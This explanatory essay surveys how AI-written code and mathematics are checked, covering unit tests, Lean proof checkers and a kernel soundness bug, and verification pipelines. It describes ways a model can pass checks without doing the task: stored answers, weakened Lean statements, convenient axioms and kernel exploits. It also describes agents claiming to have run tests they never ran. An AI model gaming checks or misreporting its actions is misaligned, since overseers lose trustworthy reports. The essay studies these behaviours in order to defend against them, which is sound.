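Most programs have no short list of rules that define a correct answer, so programmers usually check them with unit tests. A unit test pairs an input with the output the program should produce. Software runs the program on the input and compares the actual output with the expected one. A pass guarantees that the program gave the expected output for that input, on that computer, at that time.

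Suppose a model has to write a function that counts the even divisors of any whole number, and the tests check that it returns 12 for 252, 4 for 12 and 4 for 20. A function that returns two-thirds of the total number of divisors would pass every test, but only because each input has exactly two factors of 2. For 8, which has four divisors, three of them even, it would return 2.67. Testing more numbers with exactly two factors of 2 would raise confidence in the function without making it more correct.

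Wrong programs pass real test sets too, as Iyengar found with the short tests that Stroebl and colleagues had used.

Long use by many people doesn't remove every such error. Yamashita (2026), in *I checked Clojure's core with Lean and differential testing*, examined the built-in data structures of Clojure, an established programming language, and expected to find no bugs. Yamashita used differential testing, which runs the same operations on two implementations and compares the results. This avoids the need to specify the expected output for each case, but it misses any mistake that both implementations share. For integer and bit arithmetic, Yamashita modeled the code in Lean and searched for counterexamples.

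The search revealed 17 bugs that Yamashita could not find in Clojure's public bug reports. The main tree structure behind Clojure's maps showed no mismatch in 3 million operations. The bugs were in separate code around the trees, including the part that handles two keys with the same hash, a number that Clojure computes from a key to decide where to store it. Ordinary inputs seldom reach that code, so the 3 million operations gave very little evidence about whether it was correct.

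### What Lean checks

A proof can cover every input at once. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language. Lean expands the proof into a complete chain of small steps, called a proof term, and a component called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of the logic. Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this design in *Lecture 14* as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. It suits AI-written mathematics because nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof, or even understand the proof's strategy.

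To check the divisor function this way, someone would state in Lean that for every positive whole number n, the function returns the number of even divisors of n. A function using the two-thirds rule would fail because the statement can't be proved for it. One using a rule based on the exponent of 2 could pass, and the proof would also cover numbers that no test includes.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so anyone who could add axioms freely could prove anything. The tool Comparator guards against this. According to its entry on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, the check uses a challenge file, which contains the statement with a placeholder for the proof, and a second file with the proposed solution. The user also lists the theorems to compare and the axioms that the solution may use. Because the challenge is in a separate file, whoever writes the proof can't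 quietly change what it has to prove.

If a proof checker accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and the permitted axioms, but it may not mean what a reader thinks it means.

### The formal statement and the question

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates the problem with a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any exponent n of at least 3. However, Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

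This mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem weaker is more dangerous. If the file had covered only exponents divisible by 4, for example, it would have stated a true theorem that Fermat could prove. Lean's kernel would have been correct to accept the proof, even though the file left out the famous part of the theorem.

An expert can usually compare a short formal statement with the original. But recent statements can be very long because Lean's main library, Mathlib, doesn't yet define all the objects involved. The Xena Project blog reports that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of the theorem's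 formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

In that case, according to the blog, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The reasoning is presumably that a faulty definition would leave a real group off the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. A proof provides this kind of evidence only for statements that small errors would make false.

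#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A much larger example came in October 2026, when OpenAI announced a collection of results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) puts the collection at 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. About 45% came with some Lean code.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. According to Xena Project, none of the three had Lean code.

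We would expect this if Lean catches such errors, since a proof that relies on a wrong sign shouldn't compile. But it is weak evidence, because all three withdrawals result from a single error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so an error placed at random would probably have been in that group anyway. OpenAI had also warned in advance, in notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

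A paper can also have Lean code without Lean having checked its main result. OpenAI described the Lean files only as code that goes with the papers. Xena Project counts 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The share of manuscripts whose main theorem has a Lean proof is therefore probably below 40%.

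In early December OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also state that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that claim.

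Artificial Wasteland, a small website, had published 26 Lean files to support its mathematical statements. The site's *The Footprint Moved* (2026) checked its pages for this problem using four questions from Xena Project's post: whether the Lean statement matches the text, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses, and whether a second kernel agrees. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved and had to be corrected. Two files also failed to compile under the newest release of Lean, so a pass applies to a particular software version as well as a particular statement.

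Compiling a formal proof can also take more computing power than outsiders have, which leaves them relying on the author's word that it passes. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, the Xena Project author's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. The code compiled after Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

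### Bugs in the proof checker

Lean is a sound verifier only if its kernel has no bugs that let false proofs through. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was invalid.

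de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what happened. De Moura is Lean's creator. When the kernel processed one complicated type of definition, it dropped some of the terms before checking them. A badly formed term in that position could make the kernel accept a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean's ordinary input system would have caught the bad term, so the exploit had to send the definition directly to the kernel. The Lean team posted a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the bug.

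A second checker, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof. Its author had written it independently in a different programming language, and it did check the terms that the official kernel had dropped. But Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug, since fixed, and the disproof happened to trigger both that bug and the kernel's. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its treatment of these definitions was copied from there. Proof checkers can thus have correlated errors because of shared ancestry, as related language models do.

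Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, knowing of no case in which one had detected an error that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel. De Moura's account, published two days later, included some. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI system to search for more bugs in the Lean kernel, and nanoda caught every one the system found. These cases came from a deliberate search, so they don't show that second checkers often catch errors in proofs that people write in good faith.

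Lean's developers responded by adding four extra proof-checking kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, supervised by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner.

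A bug in the software that turns its code into a running program could still make con-leche accept an invalid proof. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure. The same bug is very unlikely to occur in the tools for both languages, so agreement between the two versions is strong evidence that no such bug affected the result.

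The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, runs each checker on valid and invalid proofs to measure false rejections and false acceptances. It ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept. Rejecting a valid proof counts for less, and speed counts for even less. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports 36 checkers and describes how mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

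For most users, kernel bugs are now a smaller risk than a mismatch between the formal statement and the author's claim. Exploiting a kernel bug takes specially built input, and several checkers must have the same weakness. But a valid proof of a statement weaker than the author claims will pass every kernel. Half a dozen kernels accepted Artificial Wasteland's files, which had this problem.

### Running a check during reasoning

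A model with access to tools can run a program before it gives a final answer. It writes the code in its trace, and the surrounding software pauses the generation, runs the code and adds the output to the context before the model continues. This is an in-trace check, but the result comes from outside the model.

Cai and colleagues describe two early methods of this kind, Program-Aided Language models and Program of Thoughts. In both, the model turns a word problem into a program and an interpreter does the calculation. This removes arithmetic slips such as "2 × 3 = 5". Errors in setting up the problem remain, because the interpreter runs the program without checking that it matches the problem.

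Suppose a model has written 10 as the number of even divisors of 252 and decides to check by trying every candidate in a Python program. If the program loops over "range(1, 252)", it stops at 251 and prints 11, when the correct answer is 12 because 252 is also an even divisor of itself. The model now has two conflicting numbers, and no outside process determines how it responds. It might look for the missing divisor, switch to 11 because the number came from a computer, or keep 10 and blame the code.

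When the model rather than the engineer runs the check, it can skip the test, pick an easy case or misread the output. Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes write a valid check and then ignore it. A correct tool result is only text in the context, so the model can ignore that too. But the model can test intermediate steps that no outside verifier would see, and it can use an error message while the whole problem is still in its context.

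#### Prose first, then Lean

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines a language-model check with the proof checker Lean. In the first system, Rethlas, one agent writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and another looks for gaps and checks that each cited theorem exists and applies. Both agents run on GPT-5.4. If the second agent finds a fault, the first revises the proof. Once a proof passes, another system, Archon, rebuilds it in Lean.

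With almost no human involvement, the combined system solved a problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. While formalising the prose proof, Archon had to fill non-trivial gaps in it and in the literature it cited. The language-model verifier had accepted the proof with those gaps in it. The theorem turned out to be true and the gaps could be filled, but the verifier's check could not have established that.

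Checking the prose first makes sense because it is quick and removes many bad ideas before anyone spends effort formalising them. Lean then determines whether the formal proof is valid. Ju and colleagues point out that after a proof passes, a person only has to confirm that the top-level statement and its definitions correctly express the intended claim, which is far less work than reading the whole proof.

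Other developers train the model to use the checker. Ju and colleagues mention Seed-Prover 1.5, which learned to call tools during training and solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam contest in Lean. Two other systems solved all 12. A reliable checker makes such long searches safe because a proof that passes is valid no matter how many earlier attempts failed. GPT-4's self-checks in the Game of 24 were not reliable enough to provide that safety.

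That holds only while the statement stays fixed. If the model also writes the statement, it can respond to a failed proof by changing the statement, and after many revisions it may end up proving an easier theorem. Comparator's separate challenge file prevents this, as long as someone other than the model wrote or checked it.

### Passing without doing the task

A program can pass the divisor tests without counting anything, by storing the expected answers and returning 12 for 252, 4 for 12 and 4 for 20. Unlike the two-thirds rule, it doesn't even attempt the task. Both pass the tests, so a training reward based on those tests would encourage either.

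In Lean, the equivalents would be to add a convenient axiom, weaken a definition or exploit a bug in the kernel. The list of permitted axioms guards against the first, the separate challenge file against the second, and the extra kernels against the third. How many of these defences a user needs depends on who wrote the proof. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes between proofs that users wrote themselves, proofs from someone they trust, and proofs from someone who is trying to trick them. An AI system under pressure to produce a pass is hard to place in these categories, and the cautious choice is to treat its proofs as if they came from someone with a motive to cheat.

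So far, this caution seems to have been mostly a precaution for the kernel itself. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to, and dismisses reports to the contrary as publicity stunts. One developer's experience can't rule out such attempts, but Breitner works on these checkers and is well placed to hear of them.

Unit tests don't offer the same reassurance. A model can pass three visible tests with three lines of code that return stored answers, whereas getting a false proof past the Lean kernel requires finding an unknown flaw in software that experts are actively attacking and repairing. An engineer can make cheating on tests harder by hiding some of them from the model, so that stored answers fail on the new inputs. The hidden tests should also differ in kind from the visible ones. If they include 8 as well as more numbers like 252,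 both the two-thirds rule and the stored answers will fail.

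## Which errors each check catches

A model can get the divisor problem wrong by writing "2 × 3 = 5", by forgetting that the divisors must be even, or by not knowing how to count divisors from a factorisation. A check that catches one of these mistakes may be unable to catch another.

*Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) gives examples of the main kinds of error. A model misreads the question if it computes an area when asked for a perimeter. It misuses knowledge if it finds a circumference with the formula for a circle's area. It takes an invalid step if it concludes "if B then A" from "if A then B", and it makes a calculation error if it gets 22 for 3 × 7.

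A check that only redid the arithmetic would miss most of the errors counted in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026). The paper classified errors in mathematical reasoning and found 230 in logic, 185 in understanding the problem, 135 in arithmetic and algebra, and 32 in knowledge of concepts. Of the errors in understanding, 69 were misread figures, tables or graphs, and 53 were conditions that the model ignored. Other models and problems would give a different mix.

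### Calculation slips

The line "2 × 3 = 5" can be shown to be wrong without any other information, so a check in any position can catch it. A program can do so with very little computation.

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, ran such a program while the model was still writing. The program checks each completed equation by substituting sample numbers for any variables and comparing the two sides. If they differ, it stops the model, deletes anything written after the faulty step and adds a note that begins "Wait, the line above is not correct" and gives the two values. The model then has to repair the step itself.

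On 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B from 62.4% to 68.0%, Gemma-4-12B from 45.2% to 48.2% and Qwen3-4B from 23.4% to 24.8%. The models wrote 6–7% more tokens. Accuracy rose by 6.0 to 10.2 percentage points among answers with a flagged equation and stayed about the same among the rest. The net gain was therefore at most about one in ten flagged answers, even though the software had pointed to the faulty line. Most of Qwen3-30B's gain came on problems it had solved in some attempts and failed in others.

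The program tests each equation alone, without the question or the earlier steps, so it can't detect a correct calculation that answers the wrong question. It may also report errors where there are none. The filters remove many equations that state a condition, but "x² = 2x + 3" would apparently get through, and the program would mark it wrong because it holds for only two values of x.

Second passes by a language model also seem to work best on slips. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b solve contest problems, look for errors in its solutions and revise them, for up to 30 rounds. On 340 Putnam contest problems, the number of right answers rose from 265 to 293. On two other problem sets, self-checking cut calculation errors from 9 to 4 and cases of shallow reasoning from 4 to 2, but it did not substantially reduce failures to understand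 the problem. The counts are small, but this pattern is unsurprising, since the model can redo a sum without rethinking what the question means.

### Invalid steps

A reasoning step can be invalid even when every equation in it is correct, because the conclusion may not follow. A program that evaluates equations will miss this error, and a check of the final answer can miss it too, because bad reasoning sometimes leads to the right number. A proof checker will catch it, but only in a formal proof.

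That leaves readers to catch many invalid steps, and language models do this unreliably. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes an error in which a rule requires both A and B, but the model applies it knowing only A. When language models judged such reasoning directly, they accepted some formally invalid steps and rejected some valid arguments that merely left out routine detail. Both mistakes occur because the judge has to decide whether a gap is harmless, and the text doesn't provide enough information to tell.

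People, too, notice missing premises less often than contradictions or invented details. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one model-written explanation of a moral judgment about an image and a short text. Participants flagged an error in 69.0% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those missing a necessary premise. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of the flags on explanations with missing premises were probably guesses. Models given the same task showed the same pattern. A confident tone made people less likely to notice errors.

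A reader can find a contradiction by comparing the two conflicting statements, but has to work out what should have been there to notice a missing premise.

### Overlooked constraints

A model overlooks a constraint when its answer meets only some of the conditions in the question. A verifier can make the same mistake by testing only the most obvious condition.

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, studied this in April 2026 with scientific claims. Each claim makes several assertions, c₁ to cₙ, and the verifier has to compare them with the evidence. The researchers contrast a strict rule with a shortcut:

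strict rule: accept if the evidence supports every one of c₁, …, cₙ

shortcut: accept if the evidence supports c*, the most prominent of them

Ordinary test sets don't distinguish between these rules, because the error in their false claims is usually in the most prominent assertion, such as a changed number. The researchers therefore wrote about 200 false claims for each of three datasets, which cover clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. They kept the prominent assertion true and put the error in something less obvious, such as the relationship between two trends.

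All eight commercial models rejected fewer of the new false claims than of the ordinary ones, on all three datasets. These are the results for charts:

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | New false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 seem more careful partly because they apply a stricter threshold, which also led them to reject nearly half of the true claims. When the researchers told Gemini 3.0 Flash to list every assertion in a claim and accept the claim only if all of them had support, it rejected more of both the new false claims and the true ones.

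The name "shortcut" may also make the problem sound simpler than it is. Giving the models the relevant facts one by one didn't consistently help, but explaining how the facts combined did. A model that checks every assertion can still accept a false one if it can't work out what the facts imply together.

Liu, Rao and colleagues then tested whether models treat their own answers the same way. GPT-4o-mini judged its answers to 200 AIME problems and 200 science questions from GPQA Diamond. A rejection counted as valid only if the answer was wrong and the model identified the exact error. On AIME, 25.6% of its rejections were valid, and on GPQA, 25.3%. The strict rule raised these figures to 29.0% and 27.3%, while an instruction to accept anything that the evidence didn't contradict lowered them to 22.6% and 20.6%. A score covering both acceptances and rejections was also lowest with that instruction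 and highest with the strict rule, which raised it from 0.287 to 0.347 on AIME and from 0.218 to 0.262 on GPQA.

A reminder to check every constraint helps a little, at least for an old and fairly weak model. The researchers did not sort the errors by kind, so the test doesn't show how many of the missed errors were overlooked constraints.

A program doesn't take this shortcut, though it can test only the constraints that someone has written down.

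### Misread questions: a coding example

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list, and the model writes `sorted(xs)[-2]`. This sorts the list from smallest to largest and returns the second-to-last entry.

In its trace, the model checks the code on [1, 2, 3] and gets 2, which is right, so the check passes. But the list has no repeated values, so the word "distinct" makes no difference. On [3, 5, 5], the function returns 5, while the right answer is 3. A test with that input and an expected value of 3 exposes the error.

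But the test catches this error only if someone supplies 3 as the expected value. If the model writes the test while still taking "second-largest" to mean "second from the end", it will enter 5, and the test will pass because the function also returns 5. The pass shows only that the code does what the model meant, and an engineer who sees it may trust the function more.

The right check depends on how the model went wrong. If it interpreted "distinct" correctly but later left it out, rereading the request may be enough, either in the trace or in a second pass. If it misinterpreted the request, it may well do so again on rereading, as Jin and colleagues' models usually did with medical images. A different model is more likely to interpret the request differently. The user can settle which interpretation is correct if they look at an example with repeated values.

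Changing the code to "sorted(set(xs))[-2]" removes the duplicates first and gives 3. But the new version stops with an error on [5, 5], because the list has no second distinct value. The user didn't say what should happen in that case, and no check can derive the answer from the request, so someone has to ask the user.

### Missing knowledge and unstated conventions

If a model has learned a false theorem, it can apply the theorem correctly, check its work and find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the checker needs information that the generator lacked, which could come from another model, a search, a formal library or an expert.

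*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, June 2026) tested a way to make such knowledge explicit. It used 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Experts had found 11 of the proofs valid and 10 flawed.

Sun's system splits a proof into small steps and has a model write out each one in more detail. For a step that concludes a, the model lists the facts it takes from the proof (Γ), the facts it takes from outside (Σ) and the routine rules it uses (T). The step is valid if:

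Γ ∪ Σ ⊢_T a

Under the rules in T, the facts in Γ and Σ together must imply a. Every outside fact needs a proof or a precise source, along with an explanation of why it applies. The model can search for sources online. To call a step flawed, it has to identify a false statement or an invalid inference, and a further pass checks that objection. If the model can neither confirm nor refute a step, the step stays open. The system accepts a proof only when it has confirmed every step, and gives up after five rounds without progress.

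These are averages over three runs:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.33 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4, Sun's step-level system | 8 | 10 |

All three simpler methods missed an error in one proof. The proof relied on a general rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, but the rule is false for the infinite spaces in the proof. The rule was stated confidently and applied correctly. Sun's system caught the error because it treated the rule as an outside fact that needed support.

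The same demand caused false alarms on three valid proofs. One treated a group as linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. Specialists in that area assume this by default, but the general definition doesn't guarantee it, so the system refused to add the assumption. The other two proofs, both of the same problem, divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The system objected because the stated condition on the matrix allows zeros there, although the kernels people normally use in this setting have only positive entries.

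A specialist would dismiss these objections quickly, but a non-specialist might be as uncertain as the system. The objections were correct in one sense, because the proofs did leave something unstated. But when a verifier rejects sound work, someone has to spend time reviewing the rejection.

Sun's step-level system judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, the same number as the sentence-by-sentence method, but it accepted one fewer flawed proof and rejected one more valid proof. It is a better choice when accepting a flawed proof does more harm than rejecting a valid one, but 21 proofs are too few to show that it is more accurate.

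### Actions that nobody observed

A model working as an agent may report that it saved a file, sent a message or ran a test when it didn't. In the coding example, it might write "I tested this on [3, 5, 5] and got 3" without having run anything. A correct function would return 3, so a second pass that receives only the final answer would find no error in the claim.

A checker needs evidence from outside the text to catch this error. The software that runs the model's tools records every call, so it can show that no test took place. A program or a person can run the function and get 5, or look for the missing file. The model can catch the error in its trace only by calling the tool and reading the result. Thinking harder about what the result should be doesn't help. DeepSeek-R1 did something like this when it checked a program by writing down what each call should return.

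The table separates these arguments about where to place a check from the measurements that bear on them.

| Error | Reasoning: which checks can catch it | Measured findings |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation slip | Any position, and a program most cheaply, because the faulty line contains all the evidence | Elimelech and colleagues: accuracy rose 6.0–10.2 points on answers with a flagged equation. Liu, Yin and colleagues: self-checking cut calculation errors from 9 to 4 |
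| Invalid step | A proof checker if the proof is formal, otherwise a careful model or person | *LogicGraph*: model judges accepted some invalid steps and rejected some valid ones. Park and colleagues: people flagged 39.4% of explanations with a missing premise |
| Overlooked constraint | A program that contains every constraint, or a model or person who lists them all first | Liu, Rao and colleagues: all eight commercial models did worse when the error was in a less prominent assertion |
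| Misread question | The person who asked, or another model that reads it differently. A test works only if its expected value comes from the right reading | Liu, Yin and colleagues: self-checking did not substantially reduce comprehension failures |
| Missing knowledge | Another model, a search, a formal library or an expert with the missing fact | Sun: judging whole proofs let through about 2 of 10 flawed proofs, and demanding support for every outside fact let through none |
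| Unobserved action | Tool records, a program that inspects the result, or a person who looks. The trace works only if the model observes the result | None of these experiments tested it |

### Deriving again, working backwards and refuting

The errors a check catches depend on its form as well as its position. A checker can derive the answer again and compare the two results. It can work backwards from the answer, testing it against the conditions in the question. Or it can try to refute the answer by looking for a contradiction or a counterexample.

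In the coding example, a model that derives the function again may write "sorted(xs)[-2]" a second time. A model that works backwards can take the 5 that the function returned for [3, 5, 5] and count the values above it. The second-largest value should have one value above it, but 5 has none, so this check works even if the model has forgotten the word "distinct". A model that tries to refute the function would look for inputs likely to break it, and lists with repeated values are an obvious choice.

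In *SVSR*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2026) compared direct derivation with proof by contradiction as ways for vision-language models to check answers. Direct derivation gave more correct verdicts overall but was strongly biased towards confirming the answer. Contradiction gave a better balance of acceptances and rejections. The researchers suggest that earlier reasoning influences a model when it derives the answer again, whereas contradiction makes it approach the problem from another side.

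The higher accuracy of direct derivation may therefore mean little, since a check that accepts every answer also scores well when most answers are right. Qian and colleagues give no figures for this comparison. They randomly mixed the two methods in their training examples. The trained model detected 69% of its errors, up from 48%, but that gain reflects the whole training process, so it doesn't show that mixing the methods helped.

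*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for backward and forward checks. The backward check tests the final answer against the conditions in the problem. It can skip a long and possibly faulty derivation, but it may accept an incomplete answer. If a problem requires all solutions and the model gives only one, that solution will still satisfy every equation. The forward check goes through the solution's main claims in order and also tests whether the answer is complete. It can locate the first bad step, but it may miss a key constraint in a long solution. Both checks can use tools for exact calculation.

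The full system runs the backward check first. If an answer fails, the system tries to revise it, and the revised answer must pass both checks from the beginning. Zou and colleagues tested seven model settings on 170 contest problems, which gave 543 right first answers and 647 wrong ones.

| Check | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.6% |
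| Backward only | 119 | 15 | 54.4% |
| Forward only | 210 | 22 | 61.4% |
| Both | 261 | 22 | 65.7% |

Checking in both directions corrected 51 more answers than the forward check alone, without changing additional correct answers to wrong ones. This supports the idea that the two checks catch partly different errors.

It is less clear which direction works better. GPT-5.4-Mini with its reasoning switched off started at 22.9% and reached 70.6% with the forward check, but only 29.4% with the backward one. A forward check makes the model work through the solution again, with tools, so much of the forward check's gain may come from reasoning the model hadn't done the first time. With a low level of reasoning switched on, the same model started at 50.6%, and the forward check raised it to 63.5% and the backward check to 61.2%. A DeepSeek model that reasoned at length started at 88.8%. It rose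 slightly with the backward check, fell to 86.5% with the forward one, and stayed at 88.8% with both together.

The backward check also requires an answer that can be tested without solving the problem again. A proposed root can be substituted into its equation, but testing the answer 10 to the divisor problem means counting the divisors again.

A checker can also replace one broad judgment with several narrow questions. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models answer each verification question in a separate call, without the original response in view. The models flagged 59% of wrong answers this way, compared with 55% when they critiqued the whole response. They accepted right answers just as often, so the small gain doesn't come from a stricter threshold.

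There is less evidence on refutation. A model told to find faults may invent them, as Llama-2 seemed to do in Huang and colleagues' experiments when the prompt hinted at a problem. Sun got a much better result by asking Gemini 3.1 Pro to find flaws or significant gaps in the First Proof solutions instead of asking whether they were correct. Gemini judged all 21 solutions correctly without the step-by-step system. But the problems and expert comments were already online, and Sun suspects that Gemini's training data included them.

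## How built-in checking changes generate-and-check pipelines

The first generate-and-check pipelines used models that wrote short solutions and seldom checked them. These pipelines sampled many solutions to each problem, then returned either the most common answer or the solution that a separate scoring model rated highest. With reasoning models, each sample takes more compute and is more often correct, and the remaining errors are harder to find.

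### From many short samples to a few long ones

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared voting with scoring at equal cost. Llama-3.1-8B wrote up to 256 solutions per problem, each at most 1,024 tokens long. A copy trained for checking then wrote up to 32 checks of each solution, and the software averaged the verdicts. If S is the number of solutions, V the number of checks per solution and λ the length of a check relative to a solution, the cost is:

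C = S(1 + λV)

A check could be twice as long as a solution, so one solution with 32 checks could take as much computation as 65 unchecked solutions. Earlier comparisons had left out the computation used for checking. On MATH, scoring needed only a quarter as many solutions as voting to match its accuracy, but it used 8 times the computation. Beating voting's best result by 3.8% took 128 times the computation.

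Those samples took little compute. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from the same year, could spend 32,768 tokens thinking about one problem, as many as 32 of Llama's longest solutions, so the same compute produces far fewer samples. Each sample is more likely to be right, which leaves a selector fewer wrong answers to remove, and the model has usually missed those errors once already in its own checking. In the earlier worked example, a second pass by such a model added only about 3 points. Agreement among samples can also reflect a shared error, as it often did in the *VeriHarness* experiments.

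Singhi and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on AIME 2025. Scoring needed 4 times the computation to match voting and 16 times to gain 2.5%. These multiples are lower than Llama's 8 and 128, but Llama-3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, also needed 4 times the computation on MATH, so the difference may have nothing to do with checking inside the trace. For both kinds of model, voting worked better when computation was limited.

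Some pipelines score partial solutions while the model is still writing. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that a strong generator can write longer correct stretches between checks. The pipeline can then check less often and use the saved computation to explore more alternatives.

### A pipeline for the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks for complete proofs, so voting on final answers isn't enough. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one model for every job, in separate calls and without web search or code:

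1. The model drafts a proof. The prompt puts rigour above reaching an answer and tells the model to report partial results instead of hiding gaps.
2. The model reviews the draft and tries to improve it.
3. Prompted as a grader, the model goes through the proof step by step and writes a bug report without repairing anything. It separates critical errors, such as a false statement, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. After a critical error, it skips the steps that depend on it. After a gap, it assumes the conclusion and continues.
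4. In an optional step, the model reviews the report and removes mistaken complaints.
5. The model corrects the proof. If it disagrees with a complaint, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. The new version goes back to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes five checks out of five. It gives up on a proof that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure several times per problem to get a correct solution. In early runs, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro hints on two problems, such as a suggestion to use induction. Later runs succeeded without hints but used more computation.

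The pipeline solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with each of three models. The comparison cited is an evaluation by MathArena, which tests models on new contests. Each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose the best one for human grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because Huang and Yang count solved problems, while the MathArena scores aren't multiples of one-sixth and so must include partial credit or averages over several runs. Huang and Yang also give five out of six as 85.7%, when it is 83.3%. MathArena later ran a more convincing test, using the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students held after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, and the model alone scored 57.7%.

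### Better checking or more reasoning?

Some of the improvement must come from giving the model more tokens to reason with. Gemini almost always used all 32,768 of its tokens on the first draft, and the drafts that Huang and Yang sampled were poor. The self-improvement step gives the model a new token budget, and they saw clear improvement at that step, before any bug report was written.

The amount of computation can't be the whole explanation, because writing 32 solutions also takes a lot of computation. But each attempt has its own limit and can't build on the others, whereas the pipeline lets the model continue a promising proof. To measure how much the bug reports help, a researcher could replace them with an instruction to keep working, while holding the total number of tokens constant. Huang and Yang report neither such a test nor their total token use.

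The closest evidence comes from Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. They ran a similar loop on the same six problems with a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and varied how the loop checked proofs. In pessimistic verification, a proof fails if any of several checks finds a flaw. The simple version checks the whole proof several times. The progressive version checks the whole proof once, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. With n rounds, it makes at most 2ⁿ − 1 checks.

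| Method | Score out of 42 | Tokens, weighted by price |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no loop | 13 | 129,000 |
| Loop with 12 checks of the whole proof | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Loop with progressive checks, up to 15 | 22 | 985,000 |

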